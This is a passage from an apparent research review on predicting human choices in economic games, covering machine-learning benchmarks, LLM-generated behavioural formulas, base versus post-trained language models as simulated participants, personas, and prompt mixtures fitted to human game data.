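For decades, economists tested these models on small collections of games, often designed to illustrate a particular theory. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) uses computer-generated games instead. Each has two players with two actions each, and payoffs between 1 and 50 points. The collection has 2,416 games, counting each player's side separately, which is 17 times as many as the largest earlier collection. In total, 4,673 Americans recruited online made 93,460 choices. Each person played 20 different games, with a new partner each time and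 no feedback until the end, so the data show how people approach an unfamiliar game before they can learn from it.

The researchers trained a neural network that uses only a game's eight payoffs to predict the share of people who choose each action. This network was their standard for the other models. A model's "completeness" is its improvement over random guessing as a percentage of the network's improvement, measured on games not used for fitting.

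| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 22% |
| One step of reasoning, with mistakes and risk aversion | 82% |
| Two steps, with the size of mistakes depending on the game | 96% |
| A mixture of steps, with all of these depending on the game | 97% |
| Neural network | 100% |

The 82% model is a considerable success for the classical theories, since it uses the same few parameters for every game. Zhu and colleagues improved on it by using small neural networks to set its noise parameters from each game's payoffs. The model still turns those parameters into choices through the level-k and quantal response formulas, so researchers can see what the added flexibility is used for. Most of it went into how reliably people choose their own best action, and less into how they judge other people's mistakes. In the fitted model, players expect their opponents to choose much more noisily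 than they do themselves, with an average η of 1.09 for opponents and 9.28 for their own choices.

To find out what makes people's choices noisier, the researchers looked for features of the games that predicted η. People responded less reliably to payoffs when finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning or when comparing two actions involved difficult trade-offs. The size and variance of the payoffs also predicted η, as did inequality between the players. The researchers combined these features into an index of complexity and tested it on 500 new games with 1,008 new people. In games with a higher index, people's choices again depended less on the difference in expected payoff. The index also correlated with how long people took to choose (0.23) and how unsure they were of their choices (0.24). These correlations are weak, but they show that the index captures some of the difficulty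 people experience and is not just an artifact of fitting choices.

An opponent built this way would make more mistakes in complicated games, a pattern that a single fixed η cannot reproduce. The tests cover new people and new games, though all the games come from the same generator. The study excluded games whose only equilibrium requires randomizing, such as matching pennies, so the results may not apply to them. Completeness is measured against one network rather than a noise ceiling, so a score of 97% may leave more than 3% of the predictable variation unexplained. The network predicts only the choice shares for each game, so it cannot distinguish individuals who choose consistently from those who choose at random.

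### Letting language models propose the formula

Fitting parameters is quick, but inventing a good formula has traditionally taken experts years of trial and error. Xie, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Human Strategic Behavior Modeling via Large Language Models*, automate this work with a system called AutoBM:

1. A language model reads a description of the game and proposes five behavioral models. Each proposal lists its parameters and the terms of its formula, and explains in words why each term should affect people's choices.
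2. A second language model turns each proposal into code. A standard optimizer then fits the parameters to human choices by minimizing the NLL, and the system scores the result on separate validation data.
3. The first language model examines which choices the formula predicted badly and which terms helped, and writes a short critique.
4. Using the critiques, it proposes five new models that recombine useful terms from the best ones, and five that try new ideas. The system discards the worst models and returns to step 2, for 20 rounds in all.

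The language models only propose formulas and write code. The finished opponent is an ordinary formula, with parameters fitted to human data.

Xie and colleagues tested AutoBM on three games, including the ultimatum game and the double auction. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The formula predicts the proposer's offer. In the double auction, buyers and sellers post prices for 150 seconds, and the formula predicts the buyers' bids.

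| Game | Human data | NLL of AutoBM's formula | NLL of the best established model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | 38,287 trials | 5.306 | 5.954 |
| Repeated rock-paper-scissors | 500 games of 50 rounds | 1.074 | 1.095 |
| Double auction | 17,237 bids | 4.788 | 6.037 |

In the ultimatum game, AutoBM's formula assigned people's actual offers about 1.9 times the probability that the best established model did, on a geometric average. The difference in rock-paper-scissors was only about 2%, and uniform guessing has an NLL of 1.099, so people's moves remained hard to predict. Still, the formula's most probable move was right 44% of the time, compared with 36% for the best established rule. The large gain in the auction is less impressive because there were few good models of bidding in such auctions to compare with. FunSearch, another automated method, reached an NLL of 4.986.

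The formulas are readable, and most of their terms are familiar. All three make an action's probability proportional to the exponential of a score, as quantal response does. In the ultimatum game, the score combines the money the proposer keeps, the pressure to make an acceptable offer, and a preference for even splits that grows with the amount at stake. In rock-paper-scissors, people tend to repeat recent moves, especially winning ones, but avoid playing any one move too often. The auction formula is harder to interpret because it has five terms, plus constants that the language model chose and the optimizer did not fit, such as weights of 0.7 for recent prices and 0.3 for the lowest current offer to sell. AutoBM places no limit on complexity, so its formulas could become nearly as opaque as the networks they are meant to replace.

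These tests use held-out choices from the same experiments, and the rock-paper-scissors formula predicts each move from the players' real earlier moves. The tests therefore do not show whether the ultimatum formula would work in a different bargaining game, or how the rock-paper-scissors formula would play by itself.

### Comparing the programs that describe people and language models

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses automated discovery to find how language models play differently from people. The human data come from an earlier experiment in which 411 people played up to 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 bots. Seven bots follow a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever beats their own previous move. The other eight detect and exploit patterns in the player's moves. The researchers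 had four language models from 2025 play the same bots under similar instructions.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the bots' patterns sooner. People who found a pattern eventually won at a similar rate. Against two of the fixed bots, these three models did better than chance but people did not. The two hardest adaptive bots exploited people but not these models. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open model, won less often as the game went on, perhaps because it could not use a long history.

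The researchers then used AlphaEvolve to find a behavioral model for each kind of player. Like AutoBM, it has a language model propose changes and keeps those that predict the data better, but it writes Python programs directly and rewards those that are easy to read. The researchers picked the simplest program that predicted held-out games almost as well as the best one. AlphaEvolve's best program for human players predicted their choices about as well as a recurrent neural network, and better than an established learning model that the researchers had extended for this game.

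All the selected programs learn which moves have paid off and estimate what the opponent will do next. They differ in how much they keep track of:

- The program for people counts how often the opponent has played each move. It also tends to repeat its own last move.
- The Gemini programs count how often each move follows each other move.
- The GPT 5.1 program makes these counts for every pair of previous moves.
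- The language models' programs also learn from what the moves they did not choose would have earned, while the program for people learns only from the chosen move.

The program for people predicted people's choices better than the language models' programs did, but it predicted the language models' choices worse. This held even after the researchers refitted the parameters. An unmodified language model is therefore a poor substitute for a person in this game, and an AI agent that relies on predictable habits would probably look weaker against it than against people.

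It is less certain that people keep such simple counts. Several programs of differing complexity predicted the data almost equally well, and Wang and colleagues treat the selected ones as hypotheses about how the players choose. The program fitted to people's choices can also exploit some of the bots' patterns without a detailed model of the opponent, because it learns a separate value for each move after every combination of the two players' previous moves.

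The program has two untested weaknesses as a simulated opponent. It uses one set of parameters for everyone, so it describes an average player and not the differences between good and bad ones. Its win rates closely matched people's, but the researchers measured them by replaying recorded games and having the program choose each move from the real history, which tests only next-choice prediction. They could have let the program play freely against the bots without recruiting new participants, because the bots are simple programs.

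### Language models that seem to play at a fixed level

Level-k models can also describe how language models play when they are not anchored to human data. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from 2024, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Teo varied the temperature, the prompt's wording, the numerical precision and whether the model was a base or instruction-tuned version, for 360 combinations in all, and concludes that each model's level of reasoning depends on its size and the type of game but does not change as the game goes on.

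In the two-thirds game, people's guesses are widely spread, but each model's guesses clustered at one or two numbers. The largest model picked 44.44 at every temperature. This is 100 multiplied by two-thirds twice, as in the argument that rules out high numbers, and it matches no level that starts from 50. Raising the temperature only scattered a model's guesses around its usual number, whereas people's guesses differ because they reason to different depths.

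The evidence from this game that larger models reason further is weak. Guesses decreased with model size only when two of the six models were excluded, and the remaining four would be in the expected order by chance one time in 24. The 3-billion-parameter model guessed about 1 at low numerical precision and about 45 at a higher precision, a difference that has nothing to do with depth of reasoning.

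The second game was a public goods game, in which four players each receive 20 tokens a round for ten rounds. Every token a player contributes pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so the group gains but the contributor loses. Human contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but it cut its contribution in an announced final round at only one temperature. Teo takes this as evidence that the model recalls a strategy for a type of game rather than working one out.

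But steady contributions are weak evidence that a model ignores what others do. When the researcher told the largest model how much others gave on average, it contributed 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average, compared with 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. In the repeated game, the model played with copies of itself that all contributed similar amounts, so there was little reason to cut back. A better test would place one model among players whose contributions fall. The rock-paper-scissors results also show that stronger models can adapt to an opponent during a game, so the finding may apply only to small or older models.

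Pooling players with different settings raised the relative spread of contributions from 0.109 to 0.179, close to the human value of 0.200. A simulated population of varied models can therefore come much closer to the human spread than copies of one model, although a similar spread does not guarantee a similar distribution.

### Whether bounded rationality limits what training can do

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), Teo argues that the gap between people and language models has a deeper cause. The paper describes a person's choice as

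human choice = strategic baseline + δ

where the baseline is what a fully rational player would do, and δ is the systematic deviation that arises because people have limited memory, attention and time. Language models have read the solutions to well-known games, the argument goes, so they can recall the baseline without the limits that produce δ. Prompting a model to act fair-minded or loss-averse only makes it recall examples of people behaving that way. The paper therefore concludes that the gap is not an engineering problem that fine-tuning or personas can be expected to solve.

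Some of the paper's own evidence contradicts its claim that language models play the baseline. In one study it surveys, GPT-3.5 cooperated in 65% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, compared with 37% for people. The rational baseline is never to cooperate, so the model was further from it than people were. In the same study, the model also shared more than people in the dictator game, where the baseline is to give nothing. Some other results fit the claim, such as language models picking lower numbers than people in the two-thirds game. But the survey relies largely on abstracts and lacks the size of the difference for most studies. The paper also allows the baseline to be a level-k or quantal response model where Nash equilibrium seems implausible, which makes the claim harder to refute.

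Fine-tuning can narrow the gap. Teo cites a study in which fine-tuning a model on past social-science experiments brought its answers 36% closer to people's. The result is not evidence of a limit that more or better data could not overcome.

A model can also reproduce the effects of human limitations without having them. Maia copies chess blunders, and Zhu and colleagues' network predicts departures from equilibrium, because both were trained to match what people did. Such a model may arrive at a choice differently from a person, but the other player sees only the choice, as in chess.

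The difference could matter in games unlike those in the training data. In such games, people's limitations still shape their play, but a model that has learned only the pattern of human deviations may extend it wrongly. Teo predicts that language models will also deviate from the baseline in these games, but differently from people. Teo proposes tests, including checking whether the models' choices change when the same game is reworded, but does not carry them out in the paper.

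## Base models and post-trained models as stand-ins for people

A language model starts with a rough model of human behavior because it was trained to predict text that people wrote, whereas a fitted formula starts with only what its designer puts in. Most researchers who simulate participants with language models use post-trained ones, which are easier to instruct, but two large comparisons from 2026 suggest that base models often predict people's choices better.

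### From word probabilities to a predicted choice

A language model gives a probability to every possible next word (strictly, to every token, which may be only part of a word). Researchers can turn these numbers into a predicted choice without having the model write anything. Shapira and colleagues give the model the rules of a game, the participant's role and the exchange so far. The prompt ends with a line of computer-readable text that breaks off just where the decision should appear. They then rescale the probabilities q of the decision words so that they add up to 1:

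p(accept) = q(accept) / [q(accept) + q(reject)]

If the model gives "accept" a probability of 0.54 and "reject" 0.36, the predicted chance of acceptance is 0.54/0.90, or 60%. The remaining 0.10 is spread over words that are not decisions.

The rescaled figure is unreliable when the decision words have little probability before rescaling. In base models, their share of the probability fell from about 90% to below 10% when the prompt ended with a plain "Answer:". Shapira and colleagues therefore excluded any pair of models in which either one gave the decision words less than 80% on average.

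### Why post-training could shift the probabilities

Several common post-training methods maximize a reward while penalizing departures from the base model. The best policy then has the same form as in KL-regularized planning:

π(a) ∝ π_base(a) · exp(r(a)/λ)

The base model takes the place of the anchor policy, and the reward r(a) reflects which responses human raters prefer. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that this formula can amplify even a small difference in reward. Suppose an opponent has just broken a promise, and the base model gives forgiving and retaliating a probability of 50% each. If forgiving earns 0.5 more reward, its probability rises to 62% at λ = 1 and to 99.3% at λ = 0.1, even though people may still retaliate half the time.

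Raters mostly judge a chatbot's answers, not its moves in a game, so this shift can explain poor predictions in games only if it carries over to them. Dierking and colleagues show that such shifts can spread. They trained three models to favor one side of multiple-choice questions about cultural values, such as individualism over collectivism. The models came to favor that side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the researchers had kept out of training. The models' free-form answers shifted the same way.

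The models also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to, especially when the penalty for diverging from the base model was weak. In most of these failures, the model could no longer identify which answer expressed the requested view. An instruction to play a vengeful bargainer might fail for the same reason. But this training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment does not show how large the effect is in commercial models.

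### Predicting 10,050 decisions in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model and a post-trained version from the same developer. The largest had 72 billion parameters. The models predicted people's choices in four kinds of repeated game:

| Game | What the person decides | Human decisions | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
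|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | whether to accept a share of a sum that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | whether to buy, given a seller's message about quality | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | whether to accept a price, reject it or trade with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games | which of two actions to take in each of ten rounds | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| Total | | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

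The matrix games were the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to choose the same option but prefer different ones. "Ahead" means that a model's predicted probabilities correlated better with people's decisions than the other model's did.

The researchers also dropped pairs in which both models had a correlation below 0.3. The filters left 235 of the 480 possible comparisons. Base models were still ahead without any filters, 380 to 100, but the filters account for much of the lopsidedness of the filtered result.

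The prompt format does not explain the result either. In the main comparison, base models received plain text, while post-trained models received the chat format they were trained on. Base models won 5.0 times as often as they lost when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat format. Shapira and colleagues also tried ten usable wordings in bargaining and negotiation, including instructions to predict a participant's decision and instructions to be selfish or fair. Across these wordings, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons.

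A model can have a higher correlation with human behavior and still get the frequencies wrong. A model that predicts 90% acceptance for good offers and 80% for bad ones could correlate well with people who accept 60% of the good offers and 30% of the bad ones. The correlations were also modest, with none above 0.51.

In bargaining, the gap between base and post-trained models' correlations with human behavior grew with model size, from 0.22 for models under 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The individual results suggest that the gap grew because post-training hurt the larger models' predictions more. Base models had correlations of about 0.4 at both ends of the range, while those of post-trained models fell from about 0.2 to about zero. Shapira and colleagues had expected the gap to grow if larger base models learn more about human behavior, but the larger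 base models were no better at predicting bargainers.

All the human participants had played against language models. In the first three games, they saw only a name such as Alice and did not know a program was playing. In the matrix games, they knew the opponent might be artificial, and its moves came from strategies derived from GPT-4. These records are useful for studying how people respond to an AI agent, but people might behave differently with one another.

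The study measures only how well the models predict the next choice. The models never make an offer or write a message, so a base model that predicts well here could still make a poor opponent.

### Where post-trained models predict better

The result reversed when there was no earlier play to take into account. Shapira and colleagues tested the models on the 2,416 one-shot games that Zhu and colleagues had collected, and on 1,001 choices between two lotteries. They also separated the first round of three of the repeated games from the later ones:

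| Setting | Base model ahead | Post-trained model ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |
| Bargaining, round 1 | 32 | 61 |
| Bargaining, later rounds | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation, round 1 | 33 | 39 |
| Negotiation, later rounds | 56 | 1 |
| Persuasion, round 1 | 23 | 30 |
| Persuasion, later rounds | 31 | 8 |

They attribute this to a "normative bias", in which post-training moves predictions toward what people should do. That helps in simple situations, where people come close to the norm, but hurts in repeated games, where people bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. In the one-shot games, post-trained models' predictions had an average correlation of 0.41 with the Nash equilibrium, compared with 0.28 for base models. People's choices correlated with it at 0.62.

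The evidence for the reversal is weaker than it appears in the table. In the first round, only the bargaining result is statistically significant. The lottery result depends on the model family. In Qwen, the largest family in the study, base models were ahead in 21 of 32 pairs.

The one-shot result has a more basic problem. For every model in these games, the paper's appendix lists a correlation with human choices of between −0.13 and 0.16, so no pair should have passed the 0.3 filter that the paper describes. Either the listed correlations or the description of the filter must be wrong. If the correlations are right, neither kind of model predicted these choices, and the 57 wins are weak evidence that one kind predicts people better than the other.

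The explanation also uses "norm" in two senses. Shapira and colleagues use raters' approval to explain why post-trained models do badly in repeated games, and closeness to equilibrium to explain why they do well in one-shot games. But raters tend to approve of cooperation and fairness, while the Nash equilibrium of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is to defect. A model that had learned to expect cooperation should do badly there, yet post-trained models won that game too, by 57 to 14.

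Another possibility is that post-training makes models worse at using the history. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) compared base and instruction-tuned models on tasks that require adapting to examples in the prompt, such as predicting a person's next survey answer from earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On general tests of ability, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models were worse at revising their default predictions in response to new information, though they were not less capable overall.

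This would explain why post-trained models fall behind from the second round on, even if they had no bias toward approved behavior. But it does not fully explain the bargaining result for the post-trained version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. Its correlation was −0.36, so it tended to predict acceptance where people refused. Ignoring the history would more likely give a correlation near zero, so both causes may be at work. One way to separate them is to remove the earlier rounds from the prompt and see whether the gap closes. Shapira and colleagues tried a prompt without the dialogue history, but at most five pairs gave usable predictions.

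Group surveys provide better evidence that post-training can help. On Hu and colleagues' SimBench benchmark, the post-trained version of Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters scored 27.6 and the base version 13.3. Across 13 pairs of base and post-trained models, post-training raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions where people nearly all agree, and the gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew. Post-training lowered scores when normalized entropy exceeded about 0.8, which for a question with two answers is a split of roughly 76 to 24.

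Hu and colleagues estimate that the models lost 1.7 points because post-training narrowed their answers, but gained 6.5 in other ways, probably by following instructions better. However, only the post-trained models stated percentages, while the base models' predictions came from word probabilities. Part of the gain may therefore come from describing a group well rather than choosing as its members would.

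### Psych-201 and the effect of post-training

Binz and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on a much wider range of behavior. Their dataset, Psych-201, has transcripts from hundreds of psychology experiments, with 208,021 participants and almost 26 million responses. It is 3.5 times the size of its predecessor, Psych-101. Each transcript records one person's whole session as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and every response. In one experiment, people judge whether compounds such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words.

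The experiments cover learning from rewards, gambling, memory, reasoning, language, moral judgment and other subjects. Only seven of the roughly 110 datasets that are new since Psych-101 cover economic games. These include the repeated matrix games and one-shot games that Shapira and colleagues used, so the two studies are not fully independent.

A model predicts each response from everything before it in the transcript, and its score is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of people's actual responses. Binz and colleagues compare each base model with its post-trained version using Cohen's d, the difference in average NLL divided by the spread of the NLLs. They calculate d for each experiment and average the results. Post-training made predictions worse by an average d of 0.11 for instruction-following models, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models that also process images.

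Even a d of 0.2 is small by the usual convention, but the effect was very consistent. The base model predicted people better in almost every direct comparison across the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families. If anything, the prompt format favored the post-trained models. Binz and colleagues left the chat format out of their main tests because these models predicted people even less well with it.

The gap for instruction-tuned models has widened with newer versions of Qwen, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same period, so worse base models do not explain the growing gap. This trend comes from a single model family, and nobody outside the companies can check whether the leading closed models show it too, because their base versions are not public.

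Overconfidence could explain why post-trained models have a higher NLL, but not why Binz and colleagues found lower accuracy as well. Suppose people choose A over B 70% of the time. A base model that predicts 70% has an NLL of 0.61, while a post-trained model that predicts 99% has an NLL of 1.39. Both have a top-1 accuracy of 70%, because both rank A first. A higher temperature could correct this overconfidence, but the drop in accuracy means that post-training also changes which choice a model ranks first.

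Overconfidence probably still contributes. On the tasks where Sorensen and colleagues measured accuracy, instruction tuning raised the NLL in all 50 comparisons involving Gemma and Qwen models, but it lowered accuracy far less consistently.

The losses in Psych-201 occurred in every domain and were largest in language and reasoning. They extended to risky choice, where Shapira and colleagues had found an advantage for post-trained models. Differences in metrics and tasks could explain the conflicting results. NLL heavily penalizes overconfidence, whereas overconfidence may barely affect correlation. Many of the gambling tasks in Psych-201 also run for several rounds, so a model has to learn from the person's earlier choices.

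Whether further training makes a model less humanlike depends on the training objective. Binz and colleagues fine-tuned Centaur on human choices, and it predicted people's behavior better than its base model did, even on new tasks.

### Why personas match groups better than individuals

Researchers often try to make a post-trained model more humanlike by giving it a persona, a description of the person it should simulate. Binz and colleagues tested this by placing before each transcript a short interview covering the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The effect on predictions was between −0.02 and 0.02 in Cohen's d. It was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to affect behavior.

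The transcripts already contain the person's earlier responses, which may make a persona redundant. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested personas without such transcripts. It ran 19 new studies with 1,784 people and asked a language model to predict each person's answers. A full persona contained the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation with people's answers |
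|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full persona | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the answer scale. It barely changed with the persona because a model can score well by giving everyone a typical answer. The correlation more than doubled but remained low. It compares different people's answers to the same question, so it shows whether the model can tell them apart.

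These results are compatible with studies in which personas reproduce the averages of demographic groups, because a model can predict a group's average without predicting its members' answers well. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of an equally large group support a policy. A model that knows only which group each person belongs to can predict both percentages exactly. But its predictions correlate with individual answers at only 0.2 and explain 4% of the variation, because people within each group disagree.

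Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found almost the same figure in Peng and colleagues' data. After they subtracted the average human answer to each question, the model explained 0.10% of the remaining variation without a persona, 2.19% with demographics and 4.44% with the full persona. When they compared each person's predictions with someone else's answers, the share fell to nearly zero, so the model was using the personal details, though not very effectively.

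Ahn and colleagues also reanalyzed the well-known simulation of American survey respondents with GPT-3. GPT-3's answers to the questions they examined varied about as much as people's did, but explained only 10.8% of individual differences. Predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate, both there and in the other three datasets they studied. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from personality questionnaires, where low average error often came from predictions close to the population average.

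In one dataset, participants answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, and 61% of the variation around the average was stable. The language model explained 5.3%, so random variation in people's answers is not the main obstacle. The model did much better on people's support for policies than on other questions, which suggests that personal details help most with political attitudes. Choices in games may be more like the other questions.

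For testing an AI negotiator, the spread of behavior matters more than accuracy about individuals, but personas also vary less than people do. In three of the four datasets, the simulated answers to a typical question had only 49% to 63% of the human standard deviation. A group of simulated opponents would probably include too few unusually stubborn or generous players unless a researcher selects the personas for their fit to human choices, as Manning and Horton do with their prompts.

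## Choosing prompts by their fit to human game data

If you try enough prompts, one will nearly always fit a given set of human data, but finding prompts that still work in a game nobody has played yet is much harder. Manning and Horton take candidate prompts from behavioral theory, fit them to one game, and test them on another. They first described this method in 2025 and revised it in March 2026. They use GPT-4o in all their simulations and do not change the model itself.

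### From a theory to a weighted set of prompts

The method has four steps:

1. The researcher finds human results for at least two related games, one for fitting and another for testing.
2. The researcher writes candidate prompts based on a theory that should apply to both games and to the new one. For a strategic game, the prompts might describe how many steps ahead a player thinks.
3. The model plays the first game many times under each prompt. The researcher then looks for the mixture of prompts, or the numerical settings within a prompt, that best fits people's choices.
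4. The model plays the second game with the same prompts and weights. If it predicts people better than it does without a prompt, the researcher uses the prompts to predict the new game.

For a mixture, let P be the distribution of people's choices, P_θ the model's distribution under prompt θ, and w_θ the share of simulated players who receive that prompt. The researcher chooses the weights that

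minimize d(P, Σ w_θ P_θ), subject to w_θ ≥ 0 and Σ w_θ = 1

where d is a distance between distributions, such as KL divergence. The search is quick because the model has already played under every prompt and only the weights vary. The result is a simulated population in which each prompt acts as one policy.

### The 11–20 money request game

*The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game designed to reveal how many steps ahead people reason. Two players each request a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and both receive what they request. A player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other also receives a 20-shekel bonus.

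The obvious request is 20, the largest amount a player can get for certain. In level-k terms, a player who asks for 20 is at level 0. A level-1 player expects others to ask for 20 and so asks for 19, a level-2 player asks for 18, and so on.

In equilibrium, players randomize so that every request from 15 to 20 is worth the same. Asking for 20 always earns 20, so a request for 19 has to win the bonus 5% of the time (19 + 0.05 × 20 = 20). That happens if 5% of players ask for 20. By the same reasoning, 10% ask for 19 and 15% ask for 18. The 108 economics students who played this version chose quite differently:

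| Request | Level | Equilibrium | Students | Mix of levels 0–3 and random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% | 7% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% | 12% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% | 3% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% | 3% |
| 11–14 | 6–9 | 0% | 13% | 13% |

The last column shows the shares predicted by the mix of players that Arad and Rubinstein estimated. They estimated that 32% of players choose at random. Of the rest, 5% are at level 0, 13% at level 1, 39% at level 2 and 43% at level 3. The predicted share for 18, for example, is 0.68 × 39% plus a tenth of the random choices, or about 30%. The students' explanations support this account. Most of those who asked for 17, 18 or 19 described this kind of reasoning, while those who asked for smaller amounts often said they had guessed.

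GPT-4o without a special prompt asked for 19 in 87% of 1,000 plays, and its choices had a KL divergence of 2.7 from the students' choices. Manning and Horton then wrote ten prompts. Most describe a player who varies between levels of thinking, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker." Others tell the model to take the safest amount, to pick among the lower numbers at random, or to be "Homo Economicus". The model played 100 times under each prompt, writing out its reasoning before each choice.

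The best-fitting mixture gave 47% of the weight to the prompt for levels 1 to 3 and 34% to a prompt for levels 0 to 5. The prompt for random low numbers received 11%, the one for the safest amount 7%, and one for levels 0 to 4 the remaining 1%. The other five prompts received no weight. This mixture reduced the KL divergence to 0.3. The weights do not measure how many people reason at each level, because the prompts overlap and the result depends on how GPT-4o interprets them.

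### How a prompt can fit one game and fail in the next

The prompt "randomly offer between $6 and $9" can fit how people divide $20 in a dictator game, but it fails when there is only $5 to divide. Choosing the prompt on half of the $20 data and testing it on the other half cannot reveal this failure, because both halves come from the same game with the same stakes. Such a test can detect a prompt that fits only the peculiarities of a few people.

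To demonstrate the problem, Manning and Horton used ten prompts, each telling the model to always pick a different number from 11 to 20. With the right weights, these prompts reproduced the students' choices perfectly. The researchers then turned to two variants that Arad and Rubinstein had also run. In the "costless" version, a request for 20 still earns 20, but every lower request earns a flat 17 plus any bonus. In the "cycle" version, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other player asks for 11. The most common request in both variants was 19, chosen by 40% of students in the costless version and 47% in the cycle version.

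The fixed-number prompts could not respond to the new rules and predicted both variants worse than GPT-4o did without a prompt. The level-k mixture lowered the KL divergence from 0.93 to 0.15 in the costless version and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the cycle version.

Prompts without a relevant theory can also fail at the fitting stage. The researchers tried 20 historical figures, and the best mixture was 89% Julius Caesar and 11% Confucius. Its KL divergence from the students was 2.16, hardly better than with no prompt. The simulated Caesar and Confucius also mostly asked for 19, and no set of weights can produce a range of choices from prompts that all lead to the same one.

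### Four new games

The next test used games without any earlier human data. Three were versions of the students' games with numbers from 1 to 10 and a 10-point bonus, and the fourth allowed only numbers from 1 to 7. Manning and Horton preregistered the prompts and weights and ran the simulations before 955 people played the games online. The mixture's KL divergence from people's choices was 53% to 73% lower than that of unprompted GPT-4o. But the unprompted model was slightly closer to people's choices in the costless game when measured by Wasserstein distance.

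The fixed-number prompts were easy to beat here because they used numbers outside the permitted range. A fairer baseline is to shift the students' choices down by 10 and use them as the prediction. The level-k mixture predicted better than this baseline in the basic and cycle games. The online players chose differently from the students even though the games had almost the same strategic structure, so human data from a closely related game are an imperfect guide too.

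### Tuning numbers inside a prompt

For games about sharing money, Manning and Horton used one prompt template with three numbers from 1 to 10 that set how much the player cares about the total payoff, its own payoff and fairness. They looked for three simulated players whose combined choices matched people's in six simple games. An optimization program tried 20 sets of players, using earlier results to choose what to try next. In the best set, one player had high values for all three numbers, another had low values for all three, and the third cared almost entirely about its own payoff.

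The error here is the average gap between the share of people and the share of simulated players who chose a given option. It fell from 0.42 to 0.20 in the six games used for fitting. In 20 two-stage games from the same earlier study, it fell from 0.52 to 0.17 for the first player to move and from 0.29 to 0.15 for the second. In eight new three-player games with 494 people, it fell only from 0.26 to 0.21. The prompts for strategic games therefore carried over to new games better than the prompts for sharing did.

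*Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) also puts numbers into prompts, but takes them from behavioral-economics data on traits such as risk aversion instead of searching for the best values. This brought simulated play in the ultimatum game closer to human play, mainly for the player who accepts or rejects the offer.

### 1,500 games drawn from 883,320

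Four games are too few to show how well the prompts work in general, and a researcher could pick games that favor the prompts, even by accident. Manning and Horton therefore defined a family of 883,320 games and drew 1,500 at random. In every game, two players each pick a number once. The games differ in the range of numbers, the points for each number, and the size and conditions of a bonus. In one game, players might pick a number from 5 to 14, earn two points less than that number, and each receive 10 more if their numbers differ by exactly 3. Some bonus rules reward coordination, and others let only one player win.

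The researchers recruited 4,500 people, each of whom played one game. After exclusions, they had choices from 4,249 people in 1,490 games, or about three per game. The simulated players used the same weighted prompts as before, fitted only to the 108 students.

For each game, the researchers divided the probability that the prompted agents gave to people's actual choices by the probability that a comparison model gave to them. They averaged the logarithm of this ratio over all the games. Against unprompted GPT-4o, the average was 0.43, so the prompted agents gave people's choices e^0.43 = 1.54 times as much probability, on a geometric average. The ratio was 1.48 against the cognitive hierarchy model and 1.38 against a Nash equilibrium. Where a game had several equilibria, the researchers used a standard procedure to select one.

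These ratios depend on an adjustment. A single choice to which a model gives zero probability would make its NLL infinite, so the researchers assumed that players follow the model 80% of the time and choose at random otherwise. They did not adjust the cognitive hierarchy model, in which 22% of players already choose at random. Changing the random share alters the results considerably:

| Prompted agents compared with | 5% random | 10% random | 20% random | 30% random |
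|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted GPT-4o | 1.95 | 1.74 | 1.54 | 1.41 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2.52 | 1.85 | 1.38 | 1.18 |
| Cognitive hierarchy (not adjusted) | 1.35 | 1.42 | 1.48 | 1.51 |
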